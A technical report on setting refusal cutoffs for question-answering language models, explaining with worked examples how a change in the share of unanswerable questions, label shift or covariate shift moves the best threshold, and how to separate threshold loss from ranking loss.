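# Refusal thresholds when the share of unknown questions changes: telling a misplaced cutoff from a weak score

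## Scores, cutoffs and base rates in refusal decisions

Some question-answering systems can decline a question instead of guessing, which researchers call abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in large language models, defines it as the refusal to answer a query. Usually, the system computes a score for each question and refuses when the score falls below a fixed cutoff, or threshold. Systems also refuse harmful requests, but they do so because a policy forbids the answer, not because they lack the knowledge or evidence to give a good one.

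Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions about its products. The developers tune it on 500 test questions that it can answer correctly (known questions) and 500 that it cannot (unknown questions), and they pick the score cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes. Customers mostly ask ordinary questions, and only one in twenty is unknown, so the share of unknown questions (the base rate, π) falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The model, score and cutoff haven't changed, but customers complain that the assistant keeps refusing questions it can answer. The score may be poor at telling known questions from unknown ones, in which case the developers need to replace it. Or the score may be fine but the cutoff wrong for this mix of questions, in which case they only need to change a number in a configuration file.

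Researchers commonly tune on an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), for example, trained classifiers on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable maths problems, kept 200 more pairs for validation, and set the cutoff at a probability of 0.5.

### From question to refusal

When the model is given a question, a readout produces the score. A readout is any method that turns the model's internal state or its output into one number per question. In this report, a higher score means the question is more likely known. Some researchers score unanswerability instead, and reversing their scale gives the same thing. The system gives the user the model's answer if the score is at or above the cutoff, and otherwise gives a refusal such as "I don't know".

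Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built the whole chain, from score to refusal, on four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They passed each prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and took the hidden state (the vector of activations inside the network) at the prompt's last token. A logistic regression turned this vector into a raw score. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to the labels of held-out questions, then turned the score into a probability. If the probability fell on the unanswerable side of a 0.5 cutoff, the system printed a fixed refusal and the model never wrote an answer. The datasets were again balanced, with 600 questions in each of five and 568 in the sixth.

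Four ways to compute the score recur in this work. Token probability takes the score from the model's output distribution, for example from how much of the probability falls on a single first token. Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. Agreement between samples measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights that developers fit on questions of known class.

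Scores based on logits, probes and agreement each have variants. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared two groups of tokens just before the model begins its reply, those that open a refusal and all the rest. Their score is the highest logit (the raw output value) among the rest minus the highest among the refusal openers, so zero is the natural cutoff. Luo and He (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, built a probe without regression. They averaged the hidden states for contexts that contain the answer, subtracted the average for contexts that do not, and scored new hidden states along that direction. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) likewise applies a simple threshold to a direction of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,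 used the smallest case of agreement, in which the model answers twice, the same model judges whether the answers are consistent, and the system refuses if they are not. This requires two answers and a judgement for every question, while a probe on the prompt needs one pass.

No readout is generally best. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a hidden-state probe beat first-token entropy (a measure of how spread out the first token's probabilities are) once the comparison included the model's own refusals, but entropy was better at separating hesitant errors from confident ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several works that found stated confidence limited in performance and in how well it generalises. Agreement between samples fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language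 Models* (2026) reports 1,855 answers with which all other readable samples agreed; 36 of them (2 percent) were wrong, and no cutoff on agreement can catch those.

### Ten questions worked by hand

Whatever the readout, each question ends in one of four ways.

| | System answers | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Known question | Correct answer | False refusal |
| Unknown question | Wrong answer | Correct refusal |

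Nguyen and colleagues call the same four outcomes true commitment, false abstention, false commitment and true abstention. In the table, a "known" question is one that the system answers correctly whenever it answers.

Here are ten questions, five of each class, with a cutoff of 0.50.

| Score | Class | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | known | answer | correct answer |
| 0.90 | known | answer | correct answer |
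| 0.80 | known | answer | correct answer |
| 0.70 | unknown | answer | wrong answer |
| 0.60 | known | answer | correct answer |
| 0.45 | unknown | refuse | correct refusal |
| 0.40 | known | refuse | false refusal |
| 0.30 | unknown | refuse | correct refusal |
| 0.20 | unknown | refuse | correct refusal |
| 0.10 | unknown | refuse | correct refusal |

The correct refusal rate is the share of unknown questions that the system refuses, here four of five, or 80 percent. The false refusal rate is the share of known questions that it refuses, here one of five, or 20 percent. Each of these rates is calculated within a single class. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, here five of ten, and selective risk is the error rate among the answered questions, here one of five. Coverage and selective risk pool the two classes, so their values depend on the mix of known and unknown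 questions as well as on the system.

Some papers use terms from search engines. They call the correct refusal rate "recall", as Kirichenko and colleagues do, and the share of refusals that were correct "precision". In the example, precision is four out of five, and it also pools the classes.

Moving the cutoff trades one kind of mistake for the other. At 0.75 the system refuses all five unknown questions and its selective risk drops to zero, but it also refuses two known questions out of five, and coverage falls to 30 percent. Real systems face the same trade with worse numbers. With the cutoff at zero, Nguyen and colleagues found on average 27 percent of unanswerable questions on the "answer" side, from 11 percent for the best of their ten models to 41 percent for the worst. (Their labels say whether a question is answerable, from a passage or at all, and not whether the particular model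 knows the answer.)

Coverage and selective risk move together, so two scores can be compared fairly only at the same coverage or the same selective risk. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares two scores at fixed coverage, using 614 answers to 201 questions. When the system kept the 70 percent of answers with the highest scores, accuracy was 92.6 percent for a score that drew on hidden states (a selective risk of 7.4 percent) and 88.4 percent for one that used surface features alone (11.6 percent). At 95 percent coverage the difference was within noise, as expected when only 5 percent of answers are left out.

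AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known question scores above a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half. The five known and five unknown questions form 25 pairs. The three top-scoring known questions each score above all five unknown ones, which accounts for 15 pairs. The known question at 0.60 scores above four unknown ones and the one at 0.40 scores above three. The known question therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.88. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. Nguyen and colleagues' logit margin had AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.913 across thirty combinations of model and benchmark, with a mean of 0.811.

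AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the position of the cutoff does not affect it. Squaring all ten scores keeps their order, so the score separates known from unknown questions as well as before and the AUROC is still 0.88. But 0.60 becomes 0.36 and 0.70 becomes 0.49, so the old cutoff of 0.50 now refuses two known questions and all five unknown ones. Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 restores the original decisions.

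### The price of a wrong answer

The right cutoff depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the classical rule for choosing a cutoff in pattern recognition, and it applies to question answering with very little change.

Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong answer −λ and a refusal 0, and let p be the probability that the system's answer to a given question is correct. Answering then has an expected value of

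p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Refusing is worth 0. Answering is therefore better exactly when p(1 + λ) > λ, that is, when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

If a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns (λ = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. At λ = 3 it should demand 75 percent, at λ = 9, 90 percent. At λ = 0 a refusal never pays and the best policy is to guess every time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks put models in just this position, since they give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same zero. (Their preprint pairs the 75 percent threshold with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, and their later article has 3.)

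Chow's setting uses losses instead of rewards. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) formally states that the system should refuse when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and 1/(1 + λ) for a refusal, this rule gives the same threshold.

If the scores on the ten questions are treated as probabilities, the better cutoff depends on λ, the penalty for each wrong answer. A cutoff of 0.50 gives four right answers and one wrong, and a cutoff of 0.75 gives three right and none wrong, so with λ = 1 both earn 3 points. With λ = 3, the 0.50 cutoff earns 4 − 3 = 1 point and the 0.75 cutoff still earns 3.

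The same reversal occurs between whole systems. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored published results for 2024 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7 percent of the questions correctly and 48.1 percent wrongly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1 percent correctly and 19.6 percent wrongly, and did not attempt the rest. At λ = 1, o1-preview scores −5.4 and Haiku −14.5, but at λ = 2 Haiku scores higher, with −34.1 against −53.5. Haiku leads at λ = 2 despite a much higher selective risk (about 79 percent against 53) because it attempted only a quarter of the questions and so gave fewer wrong answers. A system that refused every question would have scored zero, beating both models at either value of λ.

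No formula gives the value of the penalty λ. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and they propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. A developer who leaves the cutoff at 0.5 has in effect chosen λ = 1, even if unintentionally.

Chow's rule also requires an accurate p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing image classification, points out that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and it proposes different thresholds for different classes. A language model's raw score is often not a probability. A logit margin, for example, can be −4 or +7, so a probability threshold of 0.75 can't be applied to it directly.

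Franc and colleagues considered two goals besides minimising cost: answering as much as possible while keeping selective risk under a target, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage. They proved that the best strategy has the same form for all three goals. It ranks inputs by expected loss, accepts those below a threshold and refuses those above it, and may have to choose at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. A score therefore only has to put the questions in the right order. The threshold must be set separately, normally using a set of labelled questions, so it depends on the base rate in that set.

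### What counts as unknown

A question can be "unknown" in two ways. It may have an answer that this model would get wrong, such as the birthday of a minor official recorded in some archive. Or nobody could answer it from what is available, because it is about the future, the maths problem lacks a quantity, or the supplied passage doesn't contain the fact. Wen and colleagues treat the model's knowledge and the query's answerability as separate grounds for abstention. The model should refuse in both cases, but a readout that detects one may not detect the other.

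The second situation is much easier to label because the same label applies to every model. Ravikumar's example is a request for the current time in a named place when the system has no tool to look it up, which no model can complete correctly. By contrast, whether a model holds a particular fact has to be checked separately for each model.

Researchers decide which questions count as unknown in different ways. Kamiński and colleagues kept the labels of their six source datasets, which mix maths problems with missing information, passages without the answer and questions that nobody can settle. Luo and He used human judgements of whether a question was answerable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* bases its label on the model's answers, counting a question as unknown if none of six sampled answers was correct. This standard for "known" is generous, because one lucky answer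 in six is enough, even though a system that answers such a question once will probably get it wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly label questions by their content, with categories such as false premises and underspecified context, but for one dataset of current events they call a question unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the model's training data ended. Under that rule, the same question can be known for a new model and unknown for an old one.

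The choice of label changes the measured rates and the base rate π, even when the questions stay the same. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, marks a question as unanswerable when its passage lacks the answer, but a model may remember the fact from training. If the model answers correctly from memory, its answer is wrong under the dataset's label but correct under a label based on the model's own samples.

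## What a change in base rate does to a fixed cutoff

When the product assistant went from its test set to real customers, the base rate π fell from 0.5 to 0.05. The effect on the system depends on what else changed. In the simplest case, nothing else did. Customers ask unknown questions less often, but their known and unknown questions resemble their counterparts in the test set. Each class then has the same score distribution as before, and only the proportions of the two classes differ.

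Statisticians call this label shift, or prior probability shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) illustrates it with a disease outbreak. More people have the disease during the outbreak, so someone with a given set of symptoms is more likely to have it, but the disease still produces the same symptoms. In a refusal system, the class of the question corresponds to the disease and the score corresponds to the symptoms.

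### Rates that stay and rates that move

Suppose the scores of unknown and known questions are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of −1 and +1 respectively. The developers tune the system when the share of unknown questions, π, is 50 percent. They put the cutoff at 0, halfway between the means, which is the best place when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The system refuses questions that score below the cutoff, so the correct refusal rate (the share of unknown questions refused) is Φ(1) = 84.1 percent and the false refusal rate (the share of known questions refused) is Φ(−1) = 15.9 percent, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

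The AUROC comes from the same two curves. The difference between the score of a random known question and that of a random unknown one has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, which is the AUROC. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives the general formula, Φ(c/√2), for means that lie c standard deviations apart.

None of these three numbers depends on π, because each refusal rate covers only one class and the AUROC compares pairs with one question from each class. Most other numbers a developer might watch do depend on π. In the table, the cutoff stays at 0 except where noted, and accuracy is the share of all questions that the system handles correctly, by answering a known one or refusing an unknown one.

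| | π = 5% | π = 50% | π = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal rate | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| False refusal rate | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Refusals that are correct (precision) | 21.8% | 84.1% | 95.5% |
| Answers given to unknown questions (selective risk) | 1.0% | 15.9% | 43.0% |
| Coverage | 80.7% | 50.0% | 29.5% |
| Accuracy at cutoff 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
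| Best cutoff at equal costs | −1.47 | 0 | +0.69 |
| Accuracy at the best cutoff | 96.0% | 84.1% | 88.8% |

At π = 5 percent, nearly four in five refusals are mistakes. A developer who reads the refusal log could easily conclude that the score is useless, although it separates known from unknown questions as well as it did in testing. At π = 80 percent, with the same score and cutoff, the refusals look very accurate but the answers look very inaccurate.

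Accuracy at cutoff 0 stays at 84.1 percent for any mix of known and unknown questions because, in this symmetric example, the system is equally accurate on both classes at that cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, the system handles 93.3 percent of unknown questions and 69.1 percent of known questions correctly, so its accuracy rises from 70.4 percent at π = 5 percent to 88.5 percent at π = 80 percent.

The precision of refusals depends on π through a short formula. Writing C for the correct refusal rate and F for the false refusal rate,

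precision = πC / (πC + (1 − π)F).

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the same formula on financial data, where an official record showed which detections were real. Their detector looked for sudden moves in the price of stock index futures and marked each one as an economic announcement. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate date had a real announcement, its precision was 1.00. On first Fridays of the month, 82 percent of which were real, it was 0.91. On a wider pool of business days, about 10 percent of them real, it was 0.18. Someone who averaged the precision on the first two pools and expected it to carry over would have predicted 0.955 for the third. The formula predicted 0.177. (The prediction used each pool's own detection rate, which was 0.90 on the meeting calendar and about two thirds on the other pools, so the within-class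 rates were not perfectly constant either.)

Huang and colleagues also point out that a pool with almost no negatives provides almost no information about the false positive rate, because even a bad detector has precision near 1 there. Similarly, a system can do very well on a refusal test made up almost entirely of unanswerable questions while refusing a large share of the questions it could answer. The developers will only find out once ordinary users start using it.

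Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied the effect on 30 medical image classification tasks. They validated neural networks on balanced data, then subsampled held-out images to create test sets in which one class outnumbered another by up to ten to one. Without recalibration, accuracy on the new sets differed from its development value by up to 0.18, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 0.46. AUROC and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, stayed stable. On the 24 tasks with two classes, cutoffs tuned on the development data were no longer the best.

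### The offset in log-odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a question with score s is known are the ratio of the two score densities at s, multiplied by the ratio of the two classes. In logarithms,

log [P(known | s) / P(unknown | s)] = log [f_known(s) / f_unknown(s)] + log [(1 − π) / π].

Label shift leaves both densities alone, so only the last term changes. When the base rate goes from π to π′, the log-odds of every question move by the same amount,

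Δ = log [(1 − π′) / π′] − log [(1 − π) / π].

Lowering the share of unknown questions from 50 to 5 percent adds log 19, or 2.94, to each question's log odds of being known. Raising it from 50 to 80 percent subtracts log 4, or 1.39. Because the shift is the same for every question, their order doesn't change, but a fixed cutoff on the score now corresponds to different odds.

Tasche uses the constant order to test for label shift. Under label shift, the AUROC of the corrected probabilities on the new data equals the AUROC of the original ones on the old data, so if the two differ by more than sampling noise, something other than label shift has happened. Equal AUROCs don't confirm label shift, however. If all scores in both classes dropped by 1, for example, the AUROC would stay the same although the score distribution within each class had changed.

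For the normal scores, the logarithm of the density ratio is −(s − 1)²/2 + (s + 1)²/2, which simplifies to 2s. By Chow's rule, the system should answer when the odds exceed the penalty λ. Solving for s gives

s > ½ · log [λπ / (1 − π)].

At λ = 1 and π = 5 percent, the best cutoff is therefore ½ · log(1/19) = −1.47. It gives the following results on 1,000 questions, 50 of which are unknown.

| | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff −1.47 | Always answer |
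|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions answered | 799 | 944 | 950 |
| Known questions refused | 151 | 6 | 0 |
| Unknown questions answered | 8 | 34 | 50 |
| Unknown questions refused | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

Moving the cutoff gains almost 12 percentage points, all of it threshold loss, which is loss caused by the cutoff's position and not by the score. But a system that never refuses is right 95 percent of the time, so even at its best cutoff the score adds only about one point. Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is this rare. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett give an extreme case, in which one class outnumbers the other by 999 to 1 and always picking the larger class is right 99.9 percent of the time.

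The new cutoff also lets through 34 wrong answers instead of 8, so whether it is an improvement depends on λ. At λ = 3 the best cutoff is −0.92, which earns 854 points on the 1,000 questions, against 800 for always answering and 775 for the old cutoff of 0. The score improves on always answering by much more here than it did when the two errors were weighted equally. At λ = 19 the larger penalty for wrong answers exactly cancels the change in base rate, and the best cutoff is 0 again. A developer who tunes the cutoff on a balanced set with equal penalties and keeps it at π = 5 percent is therefore treating a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as a lost correct one.

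This trade-off between costs and base rates holds for any score. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of known questions the system answers against the share of unknown questions it answers, for every possible cutoff. Each share is calculated within its own class, so the curve does not depend on π, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) notes for classifiers in general. The best point on the curve does depend on π. Provost and Fawcett show that points of equal expected cost lie on straight lines, whose slope here is λπ/(1 − π). The best cutoff is where the highest such line touches the curve.

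In one of their examples, negatives outnumber positives by five to one. The slope is 5 with equal costs but 1/5 if missing a positive costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, so the best operating point moves to a quite different part of the curve. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) likewise finds that no operating point is ideal at every prevalence. The operating point can also be chosen to maximise the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four outcomes in one number, instead of to minimise cost. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* finds that this point moves strongly towards flagging nothing as the flagged class becomes rare.

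Because costs and class ratios multiply each other, a change in one can replace a change in the other in training as well. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives a theorem for how much to change the share of negatives in the training data so that an ordinary learning method makes the best decisions under unequal costs. It also argues that this rebalancing has little effect in practice on the classifiers that several standard methods produce.

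### Correcting the probability or moving the cutoff

The offset works the same way for the many readouts that produce a probability. The correction converts the probability to odds, multiplies the odds by 19 (for the change from 50 to 5 percent), and converts the result back to a probability. A question at 0.50 goes to 0.95, one at 0.25 to 0.86, and one at 0.05 to 0.50. Developers can apply this correction and keep the cutoff at 0.50, or leave the probabilities alone and lower the cutoff to 0.05. Either option gives the same decisions, but using both would apply the correction twice.

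If 95 percent of all questions are known, 0.95 is the right probability for a question about which the score gives no evidence either way. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) makes the same point about classifiers that abstain when their probability is close to 0.5. With one positive for every nine negatives, a calibrated model (one whose probabilities match the observed frequencies) gives 0.1 when it has no other information, so 0.5 is not the point of greatest ignorance.

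Correcting the probabilities is enough if the cutoff comes from the penalty, because λ/(1 + λ) does not depend on the base rate. It may not be enough if developers chose the cutoff to maximise some metric on a validation set. Shrikumar and colleagues compared several abstention methods under simulated label shift. Adjusting the probabilities tended to improve several of the simpler methods, but not the one that searched for its thresholds on the validation set. They note that such thresholds are not guaranteed to be the best when the class proportions change.

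The correction also needs probabilities that were well calibrated on the old questions. Alexandari and colleagues warn that neural networks' probabilities often are not, and that temperature scaling, a common fix, can leave them biased towards some classes. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number. In a two-class problem, this multiplies the log-odds by a constant, so it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged and cannot add a constant offset. Godau and colleagues therefore added a bias term, and reweighted the classes to match the expected deployment mix when they fitted it. With the recalibrated probabilities, picking the most probable class was the best rule at every class ratio they tried, and the expected cost was 25 percent lower on average than without recalibration.

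### When the mix of topics changes

So far the questions within each class have stayed the same. Suppose instead that a system gets questions on two topics, and can answer 90 percent of those on topic A and 30 percent of those on topic B. The readout gives exactly these figures, 0.90 for every A question and 0.30 for every B question. With λ = 1 the cutoff is 0.50, so the system answers the A questions and refuses the B questions.

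At first, topics A and B are equally common, and 60 percent of all questions are known. When the mix changes to 90 percent A and 10 percent B, 84 percent are known, so π falls from 40 to 16 percent. The probability that a question is known is still 0.90 for A and 0.30 for B, so refusing B questions is still correct and the cutoff does not need to move.

Applying the offset here lowers the score, even with an accurate base rate and the correct formula, because the change was not a label shift. The odds of "known" across all questions have risen from 60:40 to 84:16, a factor of 3.5. Multiplying the odds that a topic B question is known by 3.5 raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.60, so the system starts to answer topic B. It gets 30 of the 100 topic B questions right and 70 wrong, and its total over all 1,000 questions falls from 720 points to 680.

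This other kind of change is called covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given the input does not. Tasche describes it as "rather benign in principle", since the classifier needs no change. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, prove a version that fits the example. They split each input into a group, such as its topic, and its remaining features. If the groups become more or less common, but each group keeps its class proportions and the same distribution of features within each class, the class probabilities for individual cases stay the same.

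The quantities that were constant under label shift are not constant here.

| | 50:50 mix | 90:10 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate π | 40% | 16% |
| Correct refusal rate | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| False refusal rate | 25.0% | 3.6% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Best probability cutoff at λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correct refusal rate halves and the AUROC drops by 0.11, even though the readout's probabilities are as accurate as before and the cutoff is in the right place. Most unknown questions are now on topic A because A is so common, and the readout never separated A's unknown questions from its known ones.

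If the change had been a label shift with the same base rates, the correction would have been right. At the start, 75 percent of known questions and 12.5 percent of unknown questions are on topic A. If those shares stay fixed while π falls to 16 percent, topic A makes up 65 percent of the traffic and topic B 35 percent. Of the B questions, 60 percent are known, which matches the corrected probability, and the system should answer them.

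So the developer cannot tell from the base rate alone which of the two situations applies, but can tell by counting topics, which requires no labels. Under label shift, the new traffic must be a mix of the old known questions and the old unknown ones, so topic A's share must be between 12.5 and 75 percent. A share of 90 percent therefore rules out label shift.

Another warning sign is a gap between the average corrected probability and the share of known questions, which should be equal. In the 90:10 mix, the uncorrected probabilities average 0.84, which matches that share exactly, while the corrected ones average 0.93. Tasche found a similar mismatch in an invented credit-risk example where the share of defaulting borrowers was to rise from 1 to 5 percent. The label-shift formula's probabilities averaged 6 percent because the new borrowers were not a blend of the two old classes.

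Some corrections include this check. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) also adds a constant to the log-odds, but chooses it so that the average corrected probability equals the share of positive cases in a labelled pilot sample. Under label shift, with calibrated probabilities, this constant is the same as the formula's. In the two-topic example it is zero, so the correction does no damage.

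Tasche shows that many different adjustments can reach the same target average, and that choosing between them means making an assumption about what kind of shift took place. Of the eight methods he compared in an example, seven matched the target or nearly did, but the AUROC implied by their probabilities ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95.

### Which kind of shift to expect

Whether a fixed model can answer a given question does not depend on how many people ask it. If the readout used all the information in each question's text, any change in traffic would be a covariate shift, and a cutoff on its probabilities could stay where it was (leaving aside facts that change over time). But a readout loses information when it reduces a question to one number, and traffic may change in ways that number doesn't capture, in which case the cutoff may need to move.

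A cruder readout that does not distinguish the same two topics gives 0.60 to every question. This is calibrated in the 50:50 mix, but in the 90:10 mix the right figure is 0.84, which the prior correction gives. With λ = 3, the system needs a probability above 0.75 to answer. Without the correction, it refuses every question and scores zero. With the correction, it answers every question, gets 840 of 1,000 right and 160 wrong, and scores 360 points. This readout therefore needs the correction, although the same change in traffic rules it out for the earlier readout.

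Strict label shift is easiest to find in experiments, because researchers can create it by resampling one dataset class by class, as Godau and colleagues did. It may also arise in practice if a fault in a search index removes the supporting passages for a random tenth of questions. The share of questions without evidence then rises, but the scores within each class should stay close to what they were if the readout reacts to missing evidence in the usual way. New customers, a new product or a news event mostly change what people ask about, which is closer to the two-topic case. Godau and colleagues require users to verify, before applying their method, that the class causes the input, as a disease causes its visible signs. This is often doubtful when the input is a question and the class is whether the model knows the answer.

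Some class frequencies can also change a lot with little effect on refusals. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) describe a bank that routes customer messages automatically and passes a message to a human when the model is less than 90 percent confident. After an outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. To study such shifts, they resampled five text classification datasets and kept a confidence cutoff that had accepted 80 percent of the development examples. Over 200 moderately shifted test sets, the selective risk of Jev, a commercial model, rose on average from 20.5 to 20.9 percent on financial sentiment and from 3.1 to 3.9 percent on question types. Its average coverage changed by at most 1.9 points on any of the five datasets.

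These changes are small partly because the resampled classes were kinds of text rather than known and unknown items. Each kind keeps its own error rate, so the share of items the model gets wrong changes only when hard kinds become more or less common. Averaging over 200 test sets also lets changes in opposite directions cancel, so a single shift can have a larger effect than these figures suggest.

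A fixed cutoff can also become misplaced when the overall base rate stays the same. In an example from Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, a disease at first affects 40 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones, and later 50 and 10 percent. With equally many patients in each group, the overall rate is 30 percent both times, so a correction based on it would change nothing. Their theorem instead applies the offset within each group. The odds of disease are multiplied by 1.5 for older patients and by 0.44 for younger ones, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.60 for an older patient and 0.31 for a younger one. For a refusal system, this corresponds to a model update that adds knowledge on one topic and loses it on another. If the readout's scores do not reflect the update, the system needs a different cutoff for each topic, even though π is unchanged.

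## How threshold loss and ranking loss are separated

Developers often compare two readouts by a single accuracy or F1 figure, measured at each system's own cutoff. That figure depends on both the quality of the score and the position of the cutoff, so the readout with the weaker score can have the higher accuracy or F1.

In the earlier normal-score example with 5 percent of questions unknown, the readout has an AUROC of 0.92. A weaker readout has class means of −0.5 and +0.5 instead of −1 and +1, so its AUROC is only 0.76. Each readout can keep the cutoff of 0 from the balanced test set or use the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes on the new mix, which is −1.47 for the strong readout and −2.94 for the weak one. The accuracies for each readout at each cutoff are as follows.

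| | Old cutoff (0) | Best cutoff at π = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong readout (AUROC 0.92) | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| Weak readout (AUROC 0.76) | 69.1% | 95.0% |

The strong readout is more accurate in both columns. But if one team keeps the old cutoff for the strong readout while another fits a new cutoff for the weak one, the strong readout scores 84.1 percent and the weak one 95.0 percent, so the company picks the weak readout.

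The weak readout's 95.0 percent is about what a system that always answers would get, because at a cutoff of −2.94 it refuses fewer than one question in a thousand. But the reversal doesn't depend on this low refusal rate. At λ = 3, the weak readout with its best cutoff for that penalty scores 804 points on 1,000 questions, compared with 800 for always answering and 775 for the strong readout with its old cutoff.

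### Loss in use and minimum loss

To separate the two causes, count 1 for every correct answer lost to a refusal and λ for every wrong answer given. The average loss per question at cutoff t is

L(t) = (1 − π) · F(t) + λπ · (1 − C(t)),

where F is the false refusal rate and C the correct refusal rate. Let L\* be the lowest value of L over all cutoffs. The loss at the cutoff in use, t₀, is then

L(t₀) = L\* + [L(t₀) − L\*].

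The first part is the minimum loss, or ranking loss. It comes from known and unknown questions whose scores are in the wrong order, and it would be zero for a score that put every known question above every unknown one. The part in brackets is the threshold loss. For the strong readout at λ = 1, the split is

0.159 = 0.041 + 0.118.

The developers could remove about three quarters of the loss by changing the cutoff, but they would need a better score to reduce the remaining 0.041. The weak readout has a total loss of 0.050 at its fitted cutoff, all of it ranking loss.

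Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores does not change the minimum loss, because each cutoff on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one. Unlike the AUROC, the minimum loss depends on π and λ. In the balanced test set, the minimum loss was 0.159 for the strong readout and 0.309 for the weak one. At π = 5 percent, the values are much closer, at 0.041 and 0.050, although neither score has changed.

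Threshold loss also depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. The old cutoff of 0 has a threshold loss of 0.118 at λ = 1 and none at λ = 19, where it is the best cutoff. A developer who hasn't chosen a penalty can't tell whether the cutoff is misplaced.

A loss is easier to interpret when compared with the loss of a system that has no score. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, recommend dividing the expected loss by the lowest loss achievable by making the same decision every time. Here that decision is to answer everything, which gives a loss of 0.05. A normalised loss above 1 means that the system would do better to ignore its score. The strong readout's normalised loss is 3.2 with the old cutoff and 0.81 with the best one. The weak readout's is 0.998 even with its best cutoff, so its score barely reduces the loss at this base rate and penalty.

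### Finding the best cutoff on held-out questions

Developers have to estimate the minimum loss from a finite set of labelled questions. Trying every cutoff on those questions and keeping the lowest loss makes the score look better than it is.

Suppose a score is pure noise and a test set has 10 known and 10 unknown questions. Any cutoff chosen in advance gets 50 percent right on average. The best cutoff chosen after seeing the labels averages 61.7 percent, because one of the many possible cutoffs usually happens to fit those questions. A developer comparing these figures would report a threshold loss of 11.7 percentage points, even though no cutoff does better than any other on new questions. With 500 known and 500 unknown questions, the best cutoff chosen this way still averages 51.9 percent.

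To avoid this, the developer can choose the cutoff on one part of the new questions and measure the loss on the rest. This tends to overestimate the minimum loss, because a cutoff chosen from a sample is usually a little worse than the true best one. On average, the true minimum therefore lies between the loss when the cutoff is chosen and tested on the same questions and the loss when it is tested on different ones. If these two estimates are far apart, the developer needs more labels.

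In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a small constructed task to distinguish prompts that contained the evidence for an answer from prompts that gave only background. They then tested the probes on 24 new scenarios, where some prompts contained the evidence and others an irrelevant sentence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the training cutoff gave a balanced accuracy of 0.638. When they instead chose a cutoff on half of the scenarios, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves, balanced accuracy rose to 0.898 with the same probe weights.

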